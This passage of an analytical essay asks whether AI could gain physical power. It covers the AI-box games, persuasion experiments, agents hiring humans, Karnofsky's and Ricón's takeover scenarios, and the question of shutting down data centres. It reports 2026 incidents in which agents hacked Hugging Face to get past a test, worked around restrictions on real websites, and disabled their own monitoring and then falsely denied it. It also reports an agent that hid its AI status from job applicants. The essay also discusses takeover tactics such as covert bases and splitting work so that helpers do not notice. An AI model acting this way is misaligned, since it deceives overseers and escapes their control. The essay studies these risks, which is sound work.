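Developers' judgements about newer models are more worrying, though they still concern help given to people. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with known kinds and a higher one for help with novel ones. *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, Anthropic judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

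The higher threshold comes closest to the question of whether an AI could invent a decisive weapon, and the maker of one of the strongest models of late 2026 concluded that its model did not reach it. The company was judging its own product. Helping people with a novel weapon also takes much less capability than defeating humanity, so a model could reach the threshold and still be far from inventing a decisive weapon.

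A biological weapon would also give an AI much less than nanotechnology would. Whether a pandemic could kill everyone is disputed, but even one that did would leave the AI with nobody to run power stations or make computer chips. Yudkowsky's nanomachines were supposed to replace the people they killed. An AI that used a disease instead would need to get workers and factories some other way before it attacked.

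## Could an AI persuade or hire people to act for it?

An AI without a body could get people to do physical work for it. In Yudkowsky's nanotechnology story, the AI needs only one person to mix some vials, but an AI that wanted workers or soldiers would have to recruit many more. Writers on this subject often conflate three claims: that an AI could talk one person into a concession, that it could change the opinions of millions, and that it could get people to do physical work through pay, deception or loyalty. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a chatbot that changes people's views on a tax may be unable to get any of them to drive a lorry, and an AI could hire a lorry driver without changing the driver's opinions.

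### The AI-box games

The first claim comes from an old proposal to keep AI in a "box", a sealed computer whose only link to the world is a text conversation with its makers. Some people told Yudkowsky that nothing an AI typed could make them release it. In 2002 he offered to play the AI, with one of them as the gatekeeper.

The two players typed to each other in private for at least two hours. Yudkowsky was to pay the gatekeeper $10 in the first game and $20 in the second if he held out. Yudkowsky wrote detailed rules only after the second game, but says he had followed the rules for the AI player in both. Under these rules, the AI player can't offer real money or make real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing that the AI is released doesn't count. The gatekeeper can refuse for any reason or none, but has to keep talking and can't consult friends. The AI player decides what happens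 in the imaginary world. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say "here's a cure", and it counts as real in the game.

Both gatekeepers let Yudkowsky out. He later played three more games for higher stakes, winning one and losing two. Nobody outside the games knows how he won, because the rules forbid the players from revealing anything except the outcome. Yudkowsky's reason for the secrecy was that readers of a transcript would tell themselves they wouldn't have been convinced. In *Shut up and do the impossible*, he quotes some of the disbelieving responses, including one from a reader who said he could type "No" every few minutes while looking at other web pages.

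Other people have played since, with mixed results. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, reports winning as the AI, and the title of *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes another win for the AI player. *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* reports a loss to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting.

The wins refute the claim that text could never persuade someone who had firmly decided to refuse. But they are weak evidence about real AI, and Yudkowsky himself calls them "strictly anecdotal". The gatekeepers were giving up a few dollars, whereas a real one might be risking everyone's life. The winning argument may also have worked only because it was a game. One popular guess is that Yudkowsky told his opponents that a surprising result would make people take the danger of AI more seriously, an argument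 that an actual AI in a box couldn't use. A real gatekeeper could also sleep on the decision and ask colleagues, as a commenter on the losing player's post pointed out. In the game, if a gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the players treat the week as having already passed.

The losses are just as hard to interpret. Yudkowsky isn't superintelligent, and a real AI could offer a cure for cancer that worked.

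Whether an AI could persuade a gatekeeper to release it also matters less than it did in 2002. Companies now routinely connect AI systems to the internet, so most of these systems have no gatekeeper to persuade. Release would also have given an AI only an internet connection, and most of the argument about physical power concerns what an AI could do once it has one.

### Changing minds in experiments

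Researchers have tested the second claim far more thoroughly. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of trials, in which 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of about nine minutes. On average, the AI moved them 9.4 points further than a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among those who initially disagreed. A month after conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

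Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, attempted the harder task of changing how people felt about candidates in national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The effects were larger than those of typical video adverts, and about a third of the effect lasted more than a month. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the results may not carry over to a real campaign, according to Nature Asia (2025).

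The models could persuade people without deep psychological insight. In the British trials, a model told to use facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be persuasive. Giving the model personal information about the listener added less than one point. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. A second program produced a larger gain by choosing, from a dozen or more draft replies, the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to about 9.

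The facts didn't have to be true to persuade people. When told to use information, one version of GPT-4o made claims that were accurate 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that inventing facts on purpose gave no advantage. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on both the British and the election trials, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

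### AI against expert persuaders

Much of the same team then tested AI against skilled people in four experiments with 6,923 listeners (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). The researchers gave the humans a good chance. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, and the researchers paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers were professional fundraisers who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

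| Human persuaders | Points they moved listeners | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at each point in their old conversations. They improved slightly, but this could have been chance. No individual persuader did reliably better than the AI.

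The AI's lead seems to have come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made it write short replies at a human pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. So AI has already surpassed the best available humans at this kind of persuasion, but apparently by making more claims, accurate or not, rather than by finding arguments no human could think of. An AI seeking power would keep this speed advantage wherever people communicate by text, but the advantage would be less useful in a meeting.

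Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to almost nothing.

AI can get people to act as well as agree, at least when the action is easy. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. They ran two experiments with 14,779 participants in total, and in the second, talking to an AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign. But the instructions that changed opinions most were the least effective at getting signatures, and the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause. In the contest with the canvassers, listeners could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with a control group,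 and the canvassers by about 7 pence, although their firm had spent seven years raising money for that charity.

### Covert persuasion in ordinary use

In all of these experiments, researchers paid people to talk with an AI that had been instructed to persuade them. An AI trying to influence the public secretly would have to work its arguments into everyday conversations about things like recipes and spreadsheets. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 American voters. The researchers built their own chatbot and gave people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight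 weeks and then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

The eight weeks of covert persuasion would have moved support for the proposal in a ballot by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from no effect. The single open conversation would have moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive three-question measure, the covert effect was barely detectable and about a tenth as large as the open one.

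The chatbot had few opportunities to persuade users about basic income. The researchers had chosen the topic because it bears on jobs and money, and after the first five weeks they added economic news and suggested topics to the app, but 40% of the group never encountered the subject. Those who did changed their views little, probably because a passing mention is far weaker than a sustained argument. Users in the group were also slightly more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

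The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, and such effects fade. They also told the chatbot to be restrained and did not train it to persuade. Still, this is the best evidence so far about secret mass persuasion, and it suggests that an AI attempting it would have to choose between gentle hints, which do very little, and stronger arguments, which users and outside auditors can detect more easily.

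### From opinions to power

None of these trials asked anyone to give up anything important. In the contest with expert humans, 48% of people who opposed a policy supported it after a 14-minute conversation with the AI, but they lost nothing by changing their minds in a survey. If an AI asked a minister for control of the power grid, the minister would have a career to protect, colleagues to consult and opponents arguing the other side, perhaps with AI systems of their own. Important decisions also tend to need several people to agree and keep agreeing.

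Elections are the obvious way to turn small changes of opinion into power. If 1% of voters switch from one candidate to the other, the margin changes by two points, enough to reverse a close result. But the winner would still be a human politician with their own aims and no obligation to an AI whose help few people knew about.

Persuasion might be more useful to an AI for preventing action than for prompting it. Many of the safeguards that critics rely on require people to act, such as by switching a system off or passing a law. An AI that argued against such steps would be asking people to carry on as they were, which is a smaller request, closer to asking someone to sign a petition than asking an army to surrender. Nobody has tested this idea directly.

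The trials also provide little evidence about the sort of persuasion that proponents fear most, in which an AI picks one useful official and spends months trying to win him over, using money or blackmail if argument fails. They can't settle what a superintelligence could do either. The trend in the British trials implies that a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only about three points. That isn't necessarily a ceiling, because all the models persuaded people in roughly the same way, and a much more intelligent system might find a better one. But proponents who expect this are again relying on the "power of intelligence" premise rather than on the measured results.

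### Prisoners, fans and a parade

Yudkowsky and Soares make the third claim in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that an AI could get help by "paying, blackmailing, tricking, or even just asking", and compare such an AI to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison.

The comparison shows that someone can order violence and run a business without being physically present. But a crime boss built his organisation before he went to prison. His subordinates know him, expect him or his friends to reward them, and fear what will happen if they talk. Like the conquistadors, he begins with an advantage that a new AI would have to acquire. Prosecutors have also convicted many crime bosses using testimony from their own men.

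Their second example is users' loyalty to GPT-4o. When OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users protested that the company soon restored it for paying customers. Many had grown attached to the model, which was known for flattering people. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that GPT-4o wasn't trying to recruit supporters, and ask what a smart AI could achieve if it tried.

This is evidence that people will campaign for an AI they like, and that a company may give in. But the users risked little by writing posts and threatening to cancel subscriptions, and the protests that followed OpenAI's second withdrawal of the model from ChatGPT, in February 2026, did not reverse the decision. Breaking the law for an AI is a much bigger step, though an AI might not need many people to take it. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, so even if only one in a million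 would knowingly help an AI against other people, it would have hundreds of helpers. The AI would have to find them without alarming the rest, but it might be helped by how much people tell chatbots about themselves.

In the third example, hundreds of people gathered in Dublin in October 2024 for a Halloween parade that did not exist. A website that used AI-written text had advertised it. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention AI models that planned a storytelling event and invited people to it. Both cases are evidence that text on a screen can bring people to a place. But the people in Dublin had come to watch a parade, and they went home when they learned there wasn't one. An AI might use a crowd like that to block a road for an hour, but not to guard a data centre.

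### AI agents as employers

By 2026, AI agents had begun to hire people, which is closer to what a takeover would need. RentAHuman, a website launched that February, lets AI agents search for people by skill, place and price and pay them for tasks such as collecting a package or inspecting a shop. Its *Hire humans for any task* advertises more than 787,000 profiles. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, argues that an AI that hires people gains all of their physical capabilities, such as driving cars and moving objects.

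The site's actual use was much more modest. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) examined all 303 tasks publicly listed on one day about two weeks after the launch. About a third were posted through channels meant for software, though a human could have been behind any of them. The typical price was $25 per worker. The median number of applicants per task was 29, but the people or programs posting the tasks had marked only 37 as completed, and 35 of those had no record of anyone filling the job.

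Reece Rogers, a reporter for Wired, listed himself on the site at $5 an hour and received no offers, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. He then applied for work. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic for an AI start-up, and when he hesitated it sent him ten messages in a day. After two days he had earned nothing. Adi was advertising a company, and JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent, and the Law Isn't Ready* (2026) notes that the agents usually work for a business or developer who connected them to the site.

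Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, gave an agent called Luna a shop in San Francisco, a credit card and a budget of $100,000. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time workers. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, it offered some people work after a single call of five to fifteen minutes and didn't always tell them it was an AI unless they asked. Luna explained that saying so in the advert would "likely deter good applicants". It later recommended dismissing an employee, who lost the job after humans reviewed the recommendation.

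So an AI can already recruit strangers, manage them and withhold a fact that might put them off. But Luna's authority came from Andon Labs. Moneywise reports that the company's founders signed the lease and its staff approve large purchases. The workers are legally employees of Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). An AI acting against its owner's wishes would need another source of money and a company or person to sign contracts for it. It could perhaps get these by fraud or by paying someone to act as a front, but it would then have to hide that as well.

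As of mid-2026, AI agents are also unreliable managers. When about 25 journalists at Fortune gave another Andon agent a long list of things to buy, it lost track of orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made and ordered everything the night before the event. This unreliability probably won't last.

### Would the helpers notice?

Critics object that human helpers are a serious weakness in any secret plan because they can become suspicious, refuse to continue or go to the police. titotal made a version of this objection about laboratory staff, but it applies to any plan that relies on people.

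Proponents can reply that no helper has to see the plan. One person could rent a warehouse, another could receive a delivery and a third could connect some equipment, and each job would look ordinary. Mehta and Deshkumar observe that workers on RentAHuman see a description of the task but not its purpose, and have no reliable way to tell whether a human or an AI has hired them. The Manhattan Project worked partly like this, since most of its workers didn't know they were helping to build an atomic bomb.

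The Manhattan Project is a mixed example, though. It had a government's money, armed guards and wartime laws, and the scientists at its centre knew what they were making. Several of them passed secrets to the Soviet Union. Dividing up the work limited what ordinary workers could reveal, but some people still had to understand the whole project. An AI could do the central planning itself, so it would not need many of those people. It would still need anyone whose own task reveals the purpose, such as an expert who grows a dangerous virus or a technician who arms a drone.

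The risk of being reported also grows with the number of helpers. Suppose each helper independently has a 1% chance of realising something is wrong and reporting it. The chance of at least one report is about 10% with ten helpers and 63% with a hundred. If dividing the work more carefully lowers each person's chance to 0.1%, the AI can use about a hundred helpers before the risk reaches 10%. But smaller tasks require more helpers and more coordination, which cancels some of the benefit.

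A worker who reports an odd task to the police won't necessarily expose the AI behind it. The police may not be very interested in an anonymous client who paid $25 for an odd delivery, especially if nobody connects it with the other deliveries. The websites that arrange the work are better placed to see a pattern. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules that flagged 52 of the 303 tasks, with only one false alarm. RentAHuman had no such screening at the time. The rules flag tasks that are suspicious in themselves, like creating fake accounts, so they would miss a plan made entirely of innocent tasks.

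Unwitting helpers are therefore most useful for a short plan that needs few people and no suspicious steps. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest such a plan, in which an AI might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory, but it depends on an invention that lets so few people carry it out. Without that invention, the AI would need far more labour for much longer. People who had stacked shelves or delivered parcels for it without knowing its aims would have no reason to keep working once those aims became clear, unless it could pay them, frighten them or convince them that they were better off.

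## Could many AIs of human ability win without new inventions?

An AI with enough copies of itself might not need loyal helpers or new inventions. Holden Karnofsky made the best-known case for this in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes in 2022. He takes seriously the idea that a superintelligence could manipulate people and invent overpowering weapons, but his argument doesn't depend on it. He argues that AIs could win because there are so many of them, even if each one can only do what a person working remotely from a computer can do, about as well as a highly paid professional.

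By "defeat" he means that the AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He sets aside why they would want to, and asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AIs that coordinate to overthrow humanity. He then argues roughly as follows:

1. The company that trains the first human-level AI can use the same computers to run hundreds of millions of copies.
2. The copies earn money and do research, which leads to more computers and more copies.
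3. Some of them secure an "AI headquarters", a base that people can't easily shut down.
4. From there they build or capture enough military equipment to overpower everyone else, with help from the AIs that people are still using.

This argument doesn't rely on the strong form of the premise, since one AI of human ability, alone on a server, would achieve little. It works only if people supply enormous numbers of AIs and nearly all of those AIs are on the same side.

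The argument requires the AIs to be on the same side. One objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so no one group of AIs could dominate. Karnofsky replies that if AIs in general have different goals from people and are willing to work together, what matters is their total number and resources compared with those of humans. That is true if the defenders' AIs join the revolt. If half of the AIs stayed loyal, people would have a hundred million or more skilled workers of their own, as well as all the armies.

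### Counting the copies

Karnofsky took his figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimated how much computation an AI that transforms the economy would need. He assumed that such an AI would arrive around 2036, take 10^30 arithmetic operations to train, and need 10^14 operations per second to run at about human speed. The computation used for training could therefore run the AI for 10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so this is roughly 317 million years of work, or several hundred million copies running for a year each. He compares this number of copies with 5–10% of the world's working-age population, and with more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces.

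His figure for running the AI is a tenth of the report's central estimate, and his figure for training is ten times what the report expected to be available in 2036. He says that using the central estimates throughout would give more copies, but later. The number of copies depends heavily on the ratio of the two figures. If the AI took ten times as much computation to run and no more to train, there would be about 32 million copies. The estimate is also based on training that takes about a year. Computers fast enough to finish it in 100 days could run more than a billion copies at once.

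In *Set Sail For Fail?* (Nintil, 2022), José Luis Ricón disputed the count because it ignores memory. To run an AI at a useful speed, the chips have to hold its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Ricón used the example of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, which supposedly trained on 1,024 chips. Considering only how fast the chips do arithmetic, he calculated that they could run 125,000 copies, though his own inputs give closer to 85,000. But GPT-3's weights fill 350 gigabytes and each chip had at most 32 gigabytes of memory, so all the chips together could hold only about 90 copies. Even if future efficiency gains multiplied that by 100, as he allowed, the total would be far short of several hundred million.

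Ricón's correction goes too far, though, because one loaded set of weights can be used for many tasks at once. Companies serve millions of users this way, without loading a separate model for each. Every task does need its own memory for the text in progress, about 10 gigabytes for GPT-3 at its maximum text length, so the 1,024 chips have room for something like two or three thousand tasks at a time. In this example, memory therefore reduces the count by a factor of about 30 or 40 rather than 1,000.

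Nobody knows how much computation a human-level AI would need, so an updated estimate still has to use Karnofsky's guess of 10^14 operations per second. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip of the mid-2020s, can do about 10^15 operations per second at its peak, enough for ten copies. A company with a million H100s could run ten million copies if it used every chip fully and had enough memory. That is about a thirtieth of the number of copies Karnofsky estimated, mainly because he was imagining the much larger computers of 2036.

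Amodei's estimate in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) is harder to compare. He expects that by about 2027 the computers used to train a powerful model will be able to run "millions of instances" of it, at the same 10 to 100 times human speed he assumed in *Machines of Loving Grace*. At those speeds, two million instances would do as much work as 20 million to 200 million people. Later in the essay, as a thought experiment rather than a forecast, he imagines a country of 50 million geniuses who can take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours, which is equivalent to 500 million people working at normal speed.

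These estimates range from ten million workers to several hundred million, and even the lowest would make a very large organisation. The exact number probably matters less than whether the AIs could work for themselves rather than for the company that owns the computers.

### Money and a headquarters

Karnofsky expects the AIs to have the skills of scientists, software engineers and financial traders, and thinks their combined output could match or exceed everything people produce. If 300 million of them each earned $50,000 a year, they would earn $15 trillion, about an eighth of the world's output. But that many new workers would drive down the price of their work. The company would also own the earnings, so the AIs would have to divert some of the money without anyone noticing, or persuade people to hold it for them.

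Stealing or raising money online is one of the more believable parts of a takeover scenario. Ricón cites OlympusDAO, a cryptocurrency project once valued at more than a billion dollars, whose founder was known only as "Zeus". In 2021, a meat company paid hackers $11 million to get its US operations running again, and the operator of an American oil pipeline paid about $5 million. The founder and the hackers did this without showing their faces, and an AI with the same skills could presumably do it too.

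Karnofsky suggests several ways the AIs could establish a headquarters. They could recruit human allies, who would rent servers and buy property in their own names. They could deceive the company that runs them, using its servers for their own projects while everyone believes they are working on the company's. If they already operate drones and other military equipment, they could defend a piece of territory or make a deal with a government. Once a headquarters was strong enough, people might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. Its owners would officially be human, and it might be late before anyone was sure how serious the threat was.

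He also considers a more cautious world, in which people run very few human-level AIs. He thinks this could be even more dangerous, because there would be a lot of computing power and few other AIs competing for it. A single AI that broke into enough servers could make a few copies of itself, earn some money, rent more servers and repeat the process. Carl Shulman, a researcher who advised both Karnofsky and Ricón, describes this situation as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks".

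Ricón tells a more concrete story about a base in his essay. He wanted a case for AI risk that would convince people put off by science fiction, so he ruled out advanced nanotechnology, rapid self-improvement, radical new weapons and persuasion beyond the ability of the best human con artist. His AI relies instead on speed, memory and planning. He compares it to the whole staff of Google if they could communicate telepathically, remember everything and think 100 times faster. He gives it a hostile goal from the start because he is interested in whether it could win.

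In one of his scenarios, the AI poses as a reclusive engineer with an inheritance, founds a robotics company, and hires someone to represent it in person. It invents extra colleagues so that the staff don't wonder how so few people get so much done. Eventually the company's robots are good enough to run the factory, and the AI expands from there.

Ricón acknowledges the weaknesses in this scenario. The employees would be impressed by how quickly the robots improved and would probably talk about it. He also isn't sure that anyone could develop good robots without trial and error and experts on site. He concludes that, without nanotechnology, an AI needs either human cooperation or a decent number of general-purpose robots. Robots that could run a factory and keep expanding it would also be a new invention, though much less exotic than Yudkowsky's nanomachines. So Ricón hasn't entirely removed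 the need for invention, and neither has Karnofsky, whose AIs develop advanced weapons once they have a base.

Critics of such stories say that even familiar weapons take a long time to make. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from first designs to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten years to build and fit out. A large population of AIs could shorten the design work, but somebody would still have to pour the concrete and test the engines. Adding researchers doesn't speed up research proportionally either. Scientists publish more than 100 times as many papers a year as they did seventy years ago, but science has not obviously sped up.

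Defenders reply that people who know exactly what they are doing can be far faster than people who are merely competent, like the enthusiasts who finish a video game in a fraction of the time that good players need. But those enthusiasts have usually played the same game hundreds of times, whereas an AI building its first secret arms factory would be a beginner. The comparison is fairer for small drones. Many manufacturers already know how to make them, so an AI would have less to learn, but it would still need a factory and supplies.

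Governments can freeze the AIs' bank accounts, and they would blockade and sanction a headquarters that openly controlled territory. Even Vladimir Putin, with a nuclear arsenal and an obedient state, has had great trouble imposing his will on a neighbour. Karnofsky's comparison with small countries supports the idea that an AI base could survive, but not that it could take over the world.

### Can people just switch off the data centres?

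Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should be worried about them, and therefore about AIs without bodies. The comparison leaves out one of our main advantages over AIs. They run in buildings on Earth that people own, so people could cut off their electricity, which we couldn't do to humans on another planet.

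He accepts that if the AIs' intentions became obvious, people could attack or shut down the few areas where most servers are. He answers that the AIs could keep a huge population in a relatively small space, perhaps underground, or spread it over many sites. Present hardware makes this difficult. The table below uses his figure of 10^14 operations per second and assumes H100 chips running at peak speed and drawing 1.3 kilowatts each, including cooling.

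| Copies at human speed | Chips | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1.3 megawatts |
| 1 million | 100,000 | 130 megawatts |
| 10 million | 1 million | 1.3 gigawatts |
| 317 million | About 32 million | About 41 gigawatts |

A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt, so the full population would need around forty of them, and still four if chips were ten times as efficient. An AI could plausibly hide 10,000 copies, the equivalent of a large company's staff, in an ordinary commercial building. But many people would notice the power lines needed to run a workforce the size of a major country's, so the larger population would have to stay in data centres that people know about and believe they control.

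The smaller number would not reassure Ricón much, because he doesn't share Karnofsky's intuition that the danger comes from a large population. He thinks one fast, well-organised system would be enough. But he also thinks the AI's dependence on data centres is a weakness. In 2022, the largest models already needed at least hundreds of gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. An AI spread over thousands of ordinary machines would be very slow, because it would have to send results back and forth across the internet. It could use captured computers for simple programs, as criminals do, but its core would still need a large data centre. If the few companies that own such centres are secure, so is most of the computing power that matters, "even if 99.99% of the personal computers are not".

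Shulman replied that spreading an AI over several places is more practical than Ricón thought, and that an AI might seize a large part of a data centre's capacity without its owners noticing. Another reviewer of Ricón's essay pointed him to a simulation of training large models over the internet. Training took 1.3 to 3.5 times as long as usual, with the slowest case spread over eight cities on three continents. Ricón accepted this, but noted that every site in the simulation had specialised AI chips, whose owners would be more careful than the average person with a hacked computer. He said he would be "very surprised" if an AI could easily gain full control of a major company's servers.

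Data centres also depend on people to deliver power and replace broken parts, and those people have some leverage as long as AIs can't do the work. They can use it only if they know something is wrong. Both Karnofsky's argument and Ricón's defence therefore depend on how well companies protect and monitor their own computers. New evidence about this emerged in 2026.

### What AI agents did in 2026

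In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to be taking a hacking test, and nobody had asked them to attack a real company. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), the research institute METR found that about 700 agents took part over six days. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, trying to work out how to get past the test.

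According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, the agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and gained administrator access to several clusters of machines. Early on 12 July most of the agents stopped at once, including the ones coordinating the rest, and nobody knows why. Hugging Face locked out the others the next day. In a separate test over the following week, agents that had played no part in the attack gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's computing clusters. OpenAI discovered what had happened to Hugging Face only after this set off its alarm on 19 July.

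This is quite strong evidence on two points that were speculative when Karnofsky wrote. He said AIs would have many ways to coordinate, such as emailing each other, but did not explain in detail how they would do it. In July, hundreds of agents coordinated without anyone telling them to. Cotra wrote that they were often interested in helping their "peers" even when this did nothing for their own task. Ricón's confidence in the companies that own large computers also looks less justified than it did in 2022, because the agents gained administrator access inside a leading AI company, which took days to notice the wider problem.

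The incident is weaker evidence that AIs everywhere would unite. These agents belonged to one company and were working on the same kind of test. Their access to Hugging Face lasted days, and most of them stopped before anyone forced them to. They were also trying to get a good score, which is a much smaller aim than getting a headquarters of their own and gives an agent no obvious reason to hide for years or raise an army.

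Other incidents were smaller, but people were often slow to deal with them. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable".

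Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including US government sites. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. One model submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police marked it as spam and complained that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report it. Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal but stopped giving models live internet access in its internal evaluations.

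The delays matter more to the takeover argument than the damage does. Karnofsky's AIs need time in which people believe everything is normal, and these delays would have given them between a few days and a few months. However, the agents mostly weren't trying to deceive anyone over a long period, and companies that have had such incidents will probably watch more closely. OpenAI later disclosed less reassuring cases. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) describes two in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied it.

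### How close is that to a takeover?

Cotra thought the July incident was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 471*). She had in mind a route that begins with the AIs taking over the company that made them. Her estimate is understandable for that route, because the agents had shown concerning motives, coordination and an ability to get into important computers, including some of OpenAI's. But the percentage depends on what one counts as still left to do, and the agents had made almost no progress towards controlling anything physical.

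Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, accepts that the incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. But he worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with equally bad goals could take over "the entire internet" with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller. He thinks this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and more as AI improves. His claim is about what agents might be able to do, and he doesn't predict that they will do it. He wrote in September 2026, so the period he had in mind runs from March to September 2027, and in December 2026 it was too early to say whether he was right.

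A botnet of that size would be a disaster, but it would be less useful to the AIs than it sounds. Most of the captured machines would be far too small to run a leading model, so the AIs would still have to run in data centres. They would also need a working internet to communicate, earn money and give orders, so destroying it would hurt them along with everyone else.

AIs of human ability would probably gain more by threatening to destroy infrastructure than by trying to run it. Hospitals, banks and food suppliers depend on computer networks, and the companies that paid ransoms in 2021 did so because hackers had stopped their physical operations. But those hackers gained money, not control of the operations. An AI that demanded weapons or territory from a government would be asking for something the government could use against it, and would reveal itself as an enemy. The systems that control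 nuclear power stations would also be hard to reach because they are generally not connected to the internet, although the Stuxnet attack on Iran's centrifuges got around a similar precaution.

Amodei claims that a country of geniuses in a data centre would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. He calls the geniuses' lack of bodies "the best possible counterargument", but answers that they could take control of existing machines such as self-driving cars, build robots or speed up robotics research. He adds that people already do a great deal for others they have never met. These geniuses are far more capable than the AIs Karnofsky imagines, but they would also lack bodies.

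An AI that controlled thousands of self-driving cars could block roads, injure people and delay the police. But the cars would soon need charging at depots where people work, and someone could block the entrance with a lorry. Military drones would be far more dangerous, but they too need batteries, ammunition and repairs. An AI that suddenly seized such machines could use a good deal of force for a few hours or days. This might be enough to kill a government's leaders or defend a building, but not to control a country whose people had stopped cooperating.

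Amodei's point about people who have never met is correct, but those people usually obey because both sides trust an institution. A soldier follows a distant general's order because the army backs it. An AI inside the army's communications could imitate the general's voice, and some soldiers might act on the order before anyone checked. To keep them obeying, the AI would need officers to keep believing the imitation, or a real leader to give orders on its behalf. Many people in history have held power through a leader in this way, but many also lost it when the leader stopped listening to them.

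Large numbers of AIs therefore help much more with some parts of a takeover than with others. They could search for weaknesses in thousands of computer systems at once, run many businesses and imitate a whole army's officers, but they couldn't do physical work such as loading a lorry on their own. By late 2026, agents had shown that they could get into important computers without permission and sometimes stay unnoticed for a while, but none had used that access to gain lasting control over machines, weapons or workers. An AI could gain such control much more easily if companies and armies had already connected it to their robots and drones and were paying people to maintain them.

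## Would people hand physical control to AI?

Many proponents think an AI wouldn't have to seize robots, factories or weapons, because people would give it control of them. In a *handover*, people put AI systems in charge of machines or institutions because doing so is useful. An AI that gained power this way could avoid most of the difficulties of invention, recruitment and secrecy, since people would build and maintain its machines and pay for the electricity.

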